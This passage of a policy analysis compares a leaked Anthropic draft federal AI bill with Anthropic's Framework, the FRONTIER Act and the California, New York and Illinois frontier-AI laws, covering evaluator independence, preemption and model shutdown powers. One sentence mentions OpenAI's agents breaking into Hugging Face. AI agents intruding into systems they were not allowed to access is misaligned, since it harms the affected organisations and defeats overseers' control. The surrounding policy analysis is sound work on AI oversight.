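Anthropic's Framework had described the same problem in June as "evaluator shopping", in which companies might look for the evaluator that would ask the least of them and judge them most generously. It suggested that governments could publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and arrange public or pooled funding so that evaluators did not depend on one developer's money. Agencies could also rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes were high.

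Standards would limit how much evaluators could cut their work to win a contract, and pooled funding would make them less dependent on their clients. Random assignment would go furthest, because developers could no longer choose their evaluators.

The table compares the draft with the Framework and with the FRONTIER Act's rules for evaluators of the very largest developers.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Advanced AI Framework |
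|---|---|---|---|
| How an evaluator qualifies | Registers with Commerce and certifies itself | Obtains a licence from Commerce | Must be "qualified"; governments should explore licensing |
| Standards | None, and Commerce has no power to set them | Commerce must set minimum requirements for assessments | Governments should develop and publish them |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer, with random assignment as an option |
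| Money | The developer may pay if the payment does not depend on the result | Evaluators must report their funding sources under rules Commerce writes | Public or pooled funding |
| Ratings | None reported | None in the licensing rules | Suggested |

The draft's self-certification resembles one of the Framework's safeguards, which would have required evaluators to certify their independence from AI developers. But the Framework made this a condition of being qualified or licensed. It also suggested adding disclosure of shareholdings and board seats, and a waiting period before an evaluator's staff could join a developer. A certificate of independence is much less reliable when nobody checks the evaluator. Neither Hashim nor Stanciuc reports any ratings or random assignment in the draft, and Commerce could hardly rate evaluators if it had no power to set standards for them.

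Anthropic never firmly committed to licensing, so leaving it out of the draft is not a reversal. Leaving out standards for evaluators is a clearer departure from what Anthropic had proposed. In its summary of the Framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company wrote that governments and industry should develop the field of evaluators by "setting standards for them" and making sure they have funding and access. It did not present standards as one option among several.

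The FRONTIER Act's licence also changes an evaluator's incentives. An applicant must submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep its methods up to date as models change. Commerce may grant the licence only if it finds that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Commerce must revoke the licence if models that the evaluator verified turn out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

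Under that rule, developers would still prefer an easy evaluation, but an evaluator that approved a dangerous model to please a client could lose its whole business, while one that had complained would keep its licence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on whether the evaluators remained independent of the AI industry.

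Licensing also has drawbacks, mainly delay. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would not need to hire a licensed evaluator until a year after Commerce first licensed one able to take on the work. Even if Commerce met its deadline and issued a licence immediately, the requirement could start about eighteen months after the bill became law. It would not take effect at all if Commerce licensed no one.

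The Framework proposed that evaluations start within six months of a law's enactment, which is easier if evaluators only have to register. This is probably the best argument for the draft's approach. It would be more persuasive if the draft allowed Commerce to introduce standards or a licence once enough good evaluators existed, but it does not.

### Rules that only Congress could change

Hashim called the draft "remarkably rigid". Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws that might otherwise fill the gap, so only Congress could make the rules stronger. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, thought that if Congress was going to preempt many state safety laws, it should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

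California's SB 53 shows how a company can meet fixed requirements while doing very little. Bullock wrote that xAI meets the law's requirement to publish a safety framework with a bare-bones document that describes its practices in general terms, and that the law offers no realistic way to make xAI provide the detail its competitors usually do. The House's June text would have addressed this by letting Commerce regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of such documents. A required evaluation could become just as empty if the law didn't specify what it had to contain.

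Hashim thought the rigidity was indefensible given what Anthropic's own leaders expect from AI. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, might arrive in 2027. A test written in 2026 might then be obsolete before Congress had considered replacing it.

The objection holds whether or not Clark is right. Within days of the leak, Cimino himself thought the draft's risk thresholds probably needed another look. Anthropic could change its proposal in a few weeks, but if Congress had already enacted the thresholds, changing them would have required a new law.

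Anthropic had also argued for flexible rules before. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that regulators should be able to update the rules as AI develops. In the Framework, it recommended that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers. It added that agency rulemaking could play a broader part in keeping guidance current if Congress included safeguards against "overbroad discretion".

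By September, Anthropic had reasons to be wary of that power. The department that would write the rules had forced Fable 5 offline in June. Officials could define a safe model in a way that a disfavoured company would fail, or revoke evaluators' licences and leave a developer with no evaluator to hire.

But this kind of abuse is harder through ordinary rulemaking than through a private letter. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. Companies can challenge a final rule in court. The Act also lists the grounds on which Commerce must revoke a licence and provides for expert panels to advise on licensing decisions. These protections would make a rule aimed at one company easier to spot and challenge, though they would not stop a determined official.

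Politics might have been a second reason to leave rulemaking out. In the spring, according to Zweifel-Keegan, the White House told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Cimino wrote that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. That could explain why a company hoping for Republican votes would offer a bill that gave regulators few powers. But not all Republicans ruled out rulemaking, since Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which gives Commerce broad power to make rules.

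The value of a rulemaking power also depends on who holds it. Bullock, who considers rulemaking one of the most valuable parts of the House's June text, admitted that Commerce might do the job badly. He noted that the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. Bullock still thought the power worth creating, because a more willing administration could use it and because federal agencies need years to build expertise. He also warned that the June text did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. A developer might satisfy the law by hiring the auditor and then ignore its advice.

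The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise, but not lower, the computing and financial thresholds that determine which developers it covers. Anthropic warned in the Framework that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. If it fell below the Act's threshold, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover the smaller models that had become dangerous. Anthropic's draft starts with a computing threshold ten times lower, so this problem would take longer to appear.

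### Cimino's reply

The difficulty of updating the rules was one of four main criticisms that Cimino's statement answered, along with preemption, blocking and the risk thresholds. Hashim took him to be suggesting that future policy proposals would address some of the problems other than preemption. That is much vaguer than Cimino's promise of new wording on preemption.

Cimino wrote that Anthropic wanted to make it clearer that states would keep an important role in areas such as "standards for independent evaluators", and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. The leaked draft would override some state rules on outside evaluation, so the promised wording could change the bill substantially, depending on how much authority it left to states.

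Letting states set a minimum standard for evaluators, and raise it later without waiting for Congress, would partly answer both complaints. One large state might be enough, because a developer that sells its models nationwide might find it simplest to hire an evaluator that meets the strictest state's requirements.

Bullock's July article gives a reason to doubt that this would work well. He thought the Illinois audit provisions were well designed but would probably fail because the state has limited ability to run a complicated technical programme for companies based elsewhere. He also doubted that New York's financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as Commerce could. If the revised draft returned standards to the states but still gave Commerce no power to set them, the work would fall to governments with less money and expertise. Commerce would keep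 the register of evaluators and have to rely on their findings in court, but could not require better ones.

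## Which state laws the draft would override

When Anthropic's draft leaked, three states had laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The draft would replace the main duties in these laws with federal ones. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

### What the three laws require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compared these laws with other states' bills and with international rules, and found four duties in all of them. A developer must have a safety framework, assess what dangerous things its models can do, take measures to reduce those dangers, and publish the framework, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

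The laws differ more on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets reporting deadlines that depend on how serious an incident is. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Unlike RAISE, SB 53 also protects whistleblowers.

Of California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois requires developers to use an outside evaluator. Legislators in California and New York tried to require this too but dropped it. The New York proposal met fierce opposition. California legislators added the requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the bill reached the governor. Both states' laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

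CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while the more modest ones that passed match what the industry already does. Anthropic similarly wrote, when it endorsed SB 53, that the law would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Overriding SB 53 would therefore change little about what Anthropic publishes, though the law has more effect on developers that would publish less without it.

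### What would go and what would stay

The draft would bar states from making their own rules for frontier developers on public disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reporting. California and New York would lose their reporting deadlines and their requirement that developers publish a safety framework. Illinois would also lose its audit requirement.

Federal duties would replace the overridden state laws, and some of them are stricter. Rijo reports that the draft requires developers nationwide to get an outside evaluation every 180 days, which California and New York leave optional. The draft also covers smaller models, because its computing threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of SB 53's.

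Anthropic had not settled the penalty amounts or time limits, which are blank or in brackets in the leaked text, so it is unclear whether federal fines would be as heavy as state fines. Anthropic's Framework allowed 15 days for incident reports, five times as long as New York allows.

Developers might also have to report on fewer kinds of risk. CSIS found that every state bill it examined covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of these four, the Framework lists only biological weapons. If the draft has the same list, and its override applies to all catastrophic risks, no law would require developers to publish how they keep a model from helping someone make a nerve agent. Anthropic could avoid this by limiting the override to the risks that the federal duties cover.

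The draft would leave a lot of state law alone:

- laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection;
- laws on how companies use AI, as opposed to how developers build it;
- whistleblower laws;
- state common law on liability, the rules on matters such as negligence that judges have developed case by case.

California could still punish a company whose chatbot harmed a child, for example, and a hospital could still sue a developer in state court if someone used the developer's model to help shut down the hospital's computers.

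In some cases, it would be unclear whether the draft overrides state law. For example, a state attorney general might sue a developer under an ordinary consumer protection law for exaggerating how thoroughly it had tested a model. The draft preserves consumer protection law, but the developer could argue that the lawsuit was an attempt to regulate public disclosure of risk. According to Cimino, ambiguous wording in the draft favours the states, so the attorney general should win that argument. This helps states only in unclear cases, however, and would not protect the Illinois audits, because the draft expressly overrides state evaluation rules.

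### Suspension by state courts and legislatures

Hashim found that the draft mostly treats state law the way the FRONTIER Act does. The main difference is a provision that would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

The provision concerns state orders to shut down a model that the state considers too dangerous to run, not state requirements that developers build a reliable way to shut their models down. Cimino later said that Anthropic saw a role for states in regulating the ability to shut a model down.

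State legislatures had shown little interest in either before the summer of 2026. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a "kill switch" for full shutdown. According to CSIS, this was one of the bill's most controversial parts, and none of the newer bills in California, New York or Illinois includes it. But CSIS's analysis ended in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By October, Newsom had set a deadline of 16 November for a study of a kill switch for frontier AI, according to Rijo's site, PPC Land. The draft would have limited what California could do with the results.

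Under the provision, a state judge could not order a model offline to prevent a catastrophe. People harmed by a model could still sue for damages in state court, because the draft preserves the common law on liability.

This could have odd results. If a model encouraged children to hurt themselves and could also guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a state court could probably restrict it under a child safety law but could not restrict it because of the pathogen, even though the pathogen might kill far more people.

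One reason to keep such decisions out of fifty state court systems is that a single judge's order could take a model away from the whole country, because it can be hard to block a model for only some of its users. When Commerce restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic disabled the model for everyone. Another reason is that some of the evidence might be classified, and state courts are poorly equipped to handle classified material.

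These reasons are persuasive as long as the federal government is willing to act, but much less so if Commerce ignores a serious danger, because under the draft nobody else could go to court to stop the model on those grounds. A narrower provision could have kept the decision with the federal court in Washington but let a state request an order if Commerce did not.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general could still ask a state court for an order if the Commerce secretary did nothing. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, the Act makes its own emergency orders the only way for "any federal actor" to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but that limit does not mention states.

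### How the two overrides compare

Otherwise, the two bills would take similar powers from the states. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules in three areas: risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States would keep their general laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for minors, and control over what AI their own agencies buy. States could not add to the federal rules in the three areas, which makes those rules a ceiling, although PolicyRisk calls the result a national floor for developers.

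The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act probably intend it to override state laws already in force, too. The summary from Trahan's office describes the Act as prohibiting "new substantive obligations" on developers, which could mean that existing laws would survive. But Hashim takes both bills to override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. In Representative Jay Obernolte's announcement of the bill, Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", which they would not have if the three state laws stayed in force.

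The House's June text would have gone further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* explains that it would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. That included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. States would have lost the power to write their own rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers, but Trahan's office said that state attorneys general would be able to enforce the new federal standards on these subjects.

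The June override would have expired after three years. Neither Hashim nor Stanciuc reports an expiry date for the override in Anthropic's draft. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act did not mention one in their announcement of the bill either, although they had developed it from the June text.

If an override expires after three years, the companies that want to keep it have to win a new vote in Congress, whereas opponents would need to win one to end an override with no expiry date. Congress often fails to act on technology even when many members want it to, so if Anthropic's override has no end date, states could wait indefinitely for Congress to update the federal rules. The June text would have ended both its override and the authority of the federal AI standards centre after three years, so the states would have recovered their powers just as the federal government lost some of its own.

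### Would the states get enough in return?

AI companies would mostly prefer one set of federal rules to fifty sets of state rules, and the Trump administration also wants to limit state AI laws. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on these laws in 2025 but dropped it, and an executive order that December created a task force to challenge them in court. Preemption is therefore valuable to people who might otherwise resist federal regulation. Safety advocates argue that Congress should offer it only in exchange for strong federal rules, and that Anthropic's draft would override state laws without establishing such rules.

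They had applied this test before Anthropic's draft appeared. In June, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that the House text did not. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the text would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling and keep states from dealing with new harms. Bullock considered the same text the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption.

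Bullock's verdict on the June text does not apply directly to Anthropic's draft. The June text overrode more state law, so it needed stronger federal rules to compensate. Anthropic's draft overrides less, but its federal rules are also weaker, especially for evaluators.

Compared with state law as it stood in October 2026, the draft is not obviously a bad trade. California and New York would get compulsory evaluations that their own legislatures had failed to pass, and every other state except Illinois would get frontier rules it lacked. Illinois would lose the most, because it already requires audits and sets some standards for the auditors, though Bullock had doubted that the state could run its programme well.

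The advocates' argument is stronger for future laws. California dropped compulsory evaluation in 2025, and within about a year Illinois had adopted it. States can copy each other and then go a little further. Hashim wrote that stronger state laws were imminent and that the summer's incidents had made Congress more willing to act. He feared that the draft would use up this opportunity on weak rules and prevent better ones. Congress would find it hard to trade preemption for tougher rules later, because the industry would already have it.

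A federal law can also override state laws before its own rules are ready to replace them. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem about OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, arguing that an override is quick to enact but evaluation methods and certified assessors take years to develop.

The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable to this problem than Anthropic's draft, because evaluators under the act would need licences before they could start. That delay would end once the Commerce Department issued the licences, but Anthropic's draft would leave evaluators without standards until Congress changed the law.

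### The draft against Anthropic's own framework

Anthropic's Framework, published in June, rejected preemption unless Congress enacts "a rigorous federal regime that meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the document. Quartz interpreted this to mean that existing state rules should stay in place until then. It also quoted Amodei as saying that it was "time to go beyond transparency" to binding regulation. The California and New York laws mostly concern transparency, so by Amodei's reasoning a federal replacement should do considerably more.

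The draft includes many of the Framework's measures but does worse on blocking, because it leaves out the Framework's strongest option, an agency that could act without first going to court. Anthropic could fairly reply that the draft didn't need that option to pass the test, because the Framework gave policymakers several, including going through the courts.

That reply does not hold for evaluators, because the Framework recommended standards for them outright and the draft has none. So even on a generous reading of the Framework, the draft does not meet the condition for preemption.

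The Framework's second condition was that even a strong federal law should override states only on the specific functions that Congress has "expressly chosen to occupy". Anthropic gave evaluator licensing as an example. But the draft has no licensing, and it would remove Illinois's requirement that auditors be competent without replacing it with a federal one. No government would then decide who was competent to evaluate a frontier model.

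The draft is closer to the Framework on lawsuits. It preserves the common law on liability, and the Framework said that following the federal rules should not make a company immune from liability under state law. The draft's ban on suspensions by state courts is harder to reconcile with the Framework, which also said that federal law should not displace state common-law claims outside the functions Congress had taken over. People who bring such claims often ask a judge to stop the dangerous conduct and award damages. Anthropic could answer that the draft takes over the function of blocking models. But its examples in the Framework were testing, licensing and reporting, none of which involved taking away a court's power to stop a danger.

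### Cimino's defence and Mowshowitz's answer

Cimino agreed with the principle behind the advocates' complaint. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only if it passed "a very strong federal standard". He said any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and should leave the country with a generally stronger and broader policy than individual states could achieve. He thought common federal standards made sense for disclosing test results and reporting incidents. He also pointed to what the draft leaves to the states.

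He added that preemption is common in federal law, citing nuclear safety under the Atomic Energy Act and the rules for high-risk medical devices. Both are real examples, but in both the federal government does much more than it would under Anthropic's draft, which doesn't require a developer to get any government approval before releasing a model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor before it may operate, and the Food and Drug Administration examines the evidence on most high-risk devices before a company may sell them. The Supreme Court has held that this full review shields a device's maker from many state lawsuits, but it largely refused the same protection for devices that had reached the market through a lighter process. The states give up more when the federal review is more thorough, which is close to what the safety advocates were asking for.

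The nuclear example also shows that states can keep considerable power under preemption. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep its moratorium on new plants because the state had acted for economic reasons. Under the draft, a state might similarly try to restrict a model on grounds other than catastrophic risk, but it would need a reason that a court would believe.

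Mowshowitz thought Cimino's defence was better than hearing that Anthropic had fully meant what the draft said, but he still found the position unacceptable because "This was not a 'very strong federal standard.'" He is right if the draft is measured against the Framework. Cimino said Anthropic would update the wording to match the Framework's intentions, which implies that the leaked version did not match them closely enough. He did not try to show that the draft met the standard he had described.

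Finally, Cimino wrote that some members of Congress have "deep reservations" about passing a bill that does not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. A company that wants a law to pass has to offer those members something, and a Republican Congress might never pass a bill with no limits on the states. Advocates of federal rules have to take this seriously, because even a perfect bill would leave most of the country with no frontier law if it failed.

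But preemption can also lose votes. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Cimino did not say that any member had asked for the ban on suspensions by state courts and legislatures, and the FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, does not include it.

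## What legislators objected to

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, appears to be the only legislator who publicly criticized Anthropic's leaked draft. He sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, which the draft would override. He posted his criticism on X within three days of the leak. Hashim links to the post as an example of wide criticism from safety advocates, but does not quote it or say which provisions Bores disliked.

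Bores was an awkward critic for Anthropic because a group it backs had spent money to help him. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported in February that the Democratic arm of Public First Action was spending $450,000 to support his campaign for a Manhattan seat in Congress. A rival group backed by AI billionaires had already spent $1.1 million attacking him. Bores therefore had little reason to antagonize Anthropic, although he had an interest in defending his own law.

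State Senator Scott Wiener of California and Representative Daniel Didech of Illinois, both Democrats, were behind the other two state laws that the draft would override. Neither appears to have commented publicly on the draft. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, they joined Bores in September in asking the leading AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, under an agreement that outsiders could verify. They made that request to the whole industry a month before the leak, so it is not evidence of their views on the draft.

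No member of Congress appears to have criticized or endorsed the draft on the record in the days after the leak. That includes the senators who had been negotiating their own bill, and Obernolte and Trahan, even though critics kept comparing the draft with their FRONTIER Act. This isn't very surprising, because nobody had introduced the draft, so members didn't have to vote on it, and the midterm elections were less than three weeks away. Any member who commented would also have had to explain why their office had the text, if it had received it privately.

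Many members had already taken positions on the issues the draft was meant to settle. Their statements are about other bills or AI regulation in general, so they are not objections to the draft, but they do show how those members might have received it.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's part in them

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill with the best prospects in 2026. Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had moved a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the previous Congress. Their aides said the new bill built on that one, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

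The Washington news outlet Punchbowl reported that the three senators had been close to proposing their bill, but disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. The financial news service Newsquawk, which relayed the report and attributed it to unnamed sources, said Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks from its systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power".

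Anthropic was apparently asking for a stricter disclosure rule than the senators had planned. This fits its June Framework, and the company would have had to change little, since it already publishes most of this information.

The second disagreement is harder to interpret. An injunction is an order, normally from a court, to do something or stop doing it. An "ongoing" power might let Commerce stop a model on its own authority, might let it obtain orders with no fixed end, or might never expire. The leaked draft would allow neither of the first two, because Commerce would have to go to a judge and the order would last 45 days. If Anthropic objected to a power that never expires, the draft is harder to explain, because it would itself give Commerce a continuing right to ask for orders.

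If Punchbowl's sources were right, the dispute also weakens Cimino's explanation for the draft, which was that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill without limits on regulation. Two of the most powerful Republicans in the Senate seem to have been willing to give Commerce a blocking power that Anthropic considered too broad. Republican reluctance may explain other parts of the draft, but it doesn't explain the narrow blocking power very well. Anthropic had its own reason to want a narrow one, since Commerce had forced Fable 5 offline in June.

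The only evidence here is a second-hand summary of what unnamed people told one outlet, and people in a stalled negotiation often have reasons to blame someone outside it.

The bill gained momentum in early September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce their bill as soon as the next week. Klobuchar told her that "we need to act now and not wait". Cruz said the bill addressed "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Unlike Anthropic's list of risks, his included nuclear threats and omitted cyberattacks and loss of control.

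A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on the negotiators' draft. The draft would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models, and give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. This is further evidence that Thune and Cruz were prepared to accept some kind of blocking power.

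By then the bill faced doubts within the Senate. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the lead Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations and had posted her concerns on X. The underlying disagreement was over how far a federal law should go. On 15 September, Thune told reporters he still thought the bill was the "right approach" but was unsure it would make any progress. Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, did not expect any AI bill to reach a vote.

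At the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar conceded that they were stuck and that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement. Any markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

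Everett and Gold's report appeared on 29 September, the date of the last edit to Anthropic's leaked text. No public evidence connects the two. But the draft was circulating while the main Senate bill had no agreed text, and new wording can help negotiators who are stuck.

### Why some Republicans insist on preemption

Cimino did not name the members who had reservations, but several Republicans have explained publicly why they want federal law to override state law.

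One of their arguments is about cost and competition. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, who sponsored both of the Obernolte-Trahan texts, warned in June against falling behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". She said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that separate state rules would hold American companies back while doing little for consumers. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota made a milder version of the argument in Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025). He said that AI's long-term development required a consistent national policy, but he understood why states were acting on their own, since getting anything through Congress in a reasonable time had become extremely difficult.

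Cruz has a more partisan reason. When he defended a version of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, he said it would avoid "giving the Left a backdoor" to pursue its social agenda through AI regulation, CFO Dive reported. The state laws on frontier models come from California, New York and Illinois, which all have Democratic governors and legislatures, so a Republican who shares this suspicion would value preemption even if similar federal rules replaced those laws.

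Other Republicans would rather not regulate AI companies at all. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China. President Trump called the concern about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Members who agree with them have no reason to vote for a law that only adds federal duties, but they might vote for one that also removes state duties, because it may leave companies with less regulation overall.

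Republican opinion was shifting that month, at least in the Senate. Thune had called for a light touch in 2025, but he now said the threats from AI were real. He told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (*Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, 2026).

Some Republicans also firmly oppose preemption. The Texas Tribune (2025) listed four Republican senators among the fiercest opponents of the 2025 moratorium: Josh Hawley (Missouri), Rand Paul (Kentucky), Ron Johnson (Wisconsin) and Marsha Blackburn (Tennessee). Hawley called it "a huge giveaway to some of the worst corporate actors out there". Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because most of the moratorium's supporters must have voted to remove it once they had lost.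 The moratorium also offered no federal safety rules in return, so a senator who opposed it might still accept preemption in a bill that included such rules.

The constraint Anthropic described was real, but it applies to only part of the Republican party. It matters most in the Senate, where Cruz's committee would handle the bill. However, Cimino spoke of limits "at either the state or federal level". Read literally, a bill that limited the states could satisfy these Republicans even if it gave a federal agency strong powers, which is roughly what Obernolte proposed. Anthropic's draft limited the states and also gave Commerce few powers.

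### Why preemption divides Democrats

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than either party holds. Republicans who want preemption therefore need Democratic votes, and Democrats disagree about whether to provide them and what to ask for in return.

Trahan is the best-known Democrat willing to make the trade. Representatives Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California joined her in releasing the June text, and Klobuchar was negotiating over a Senate text that included an override. The case for their approach is practical, since Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, only three states had passed frontier laws, and a national law would cover every large developer. Trahan told an audience in September that her bill should "just be the start". She also argued that it would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, instead of leaving it "buried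 inside the national security apparatus". That worry was reasonable, because the administration was reviewing models that year under a framework it kept secret.

Trahan faced a backlash over it at home in Massachusetts. Roll Call reported in June that Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had been running advertisements there urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. AI Brief's *Trahan faces backlash over federal AI regulation draft* (2026), summarising a report by Axios, said that more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove preemption from the text. On 17 June, Massachusetts advocacy groups sent her a letter opposing it.

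Even a strong federal law might not satisfy state legislators, because preemption takes away their power to act, including by adding to that law later. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) described them as fearing that they would be unable to respond to AI's worst effects. Bores has the same reason to object, since he put political effort into a law that Congress could replace.

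In September Cantwell opposed overriding state law if the federal standard was too weak, and in a Senate speech she called for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards for the American people". Anthropic's draft would meet some of these demands by requiring outside evaluations nationwide, but it would probably not meet the rest, because it sets no standards for evaluators and makes it hard to block a dangerous model.

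In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* (2025), Cantwell complained that a compromise version of the moratorium would give AI and social media companies new protection from lawsuits and state regulation. She called it "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Anthropic's draft does better against this objection because it would still allow most lawsuits for damages.

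House Democratic leaders have avoided taking a clear side. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, the minority leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, even though the preemption in her bill had made it unpopular with some of his members.

Some members on the left consider the choice between state and federal rules secondary because they want much more than either bill offers. Gold reported that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna of California wanted government certification of new models, a new federal agency, and criminal penalties for companies. Anthropic's draft would look weak to both even if it left every state law in place.

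Anthropic therefore needed terms that Cruz would accept and that enough Democrats could defend. Its override was narrower than the one in the June text, which should have helped with Democrats. But Democrats such as Cantwell wanted strong federal rules in exchange for any override, and Anthropic offered weaker rules than Trahan had already obtained from Obernolte.

### A company writing its own law

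No legislator appears to have complained publicly that Anthropic drafted the bill in private. Amodei said in December that congressional offices had requested legislative language reflecting the company's approach, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. No office has identified itself, and requesting a text does not mean endorsing it, but the requests make the draft look less like an attempt to impose a bill on Congress.

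The Senate negotiators would also have had difficulty objecting to the secrecy, because their own text was not public in September, even though the leading AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving staff comments on it. OpenAI was lobbying too, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that month that Congress should prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection" and pass something before it adjourned.

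Members disagree about how large a part companies should play in regulating AI. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who rejected Trump's description of the risk as a hoax, wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first, and said Congress could then write some of those rules into law. A draft from an AI company is close to what he had in mind, although he was talking about the industry as a whole, not Anthropic. Cantwell wanted her colleagues to stop saying that "the industry can do what it wants".

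A more specific worry about a company's private draft is that busy offices may not notice what it leaves out. Any reader can see that the draft requires independent evaluation, but it takes more expertise to notice that nobody would have the power to decide which evaluators are competent. Specialists pointed this out within a weekend of getting the text, but the offices that received it privately may not have had anyone to tell them.

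### The effect on bills already in Congress

Commentators complained that the draft could weaken other bills, but as far as the public record shows, the sponsors of those bills did not. Mowshowitz thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer the draft as a "template or anchor" so late in the year. An anchor is an opening position that influences the negotiation that follows. If Cantwell demanded licensed evaluators, for instance, a Republican could reply that even Anthropic, the company best known for its concern about safety, had not asked for them. Obernolte could face the same argument from his own party over the licensing in the FRONTIER Act.

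The draft would also conflict with at least one other bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require powerful models to have a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Anthropic's draft would bar every federal body except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, so Congress could not pass both without changing one of them.

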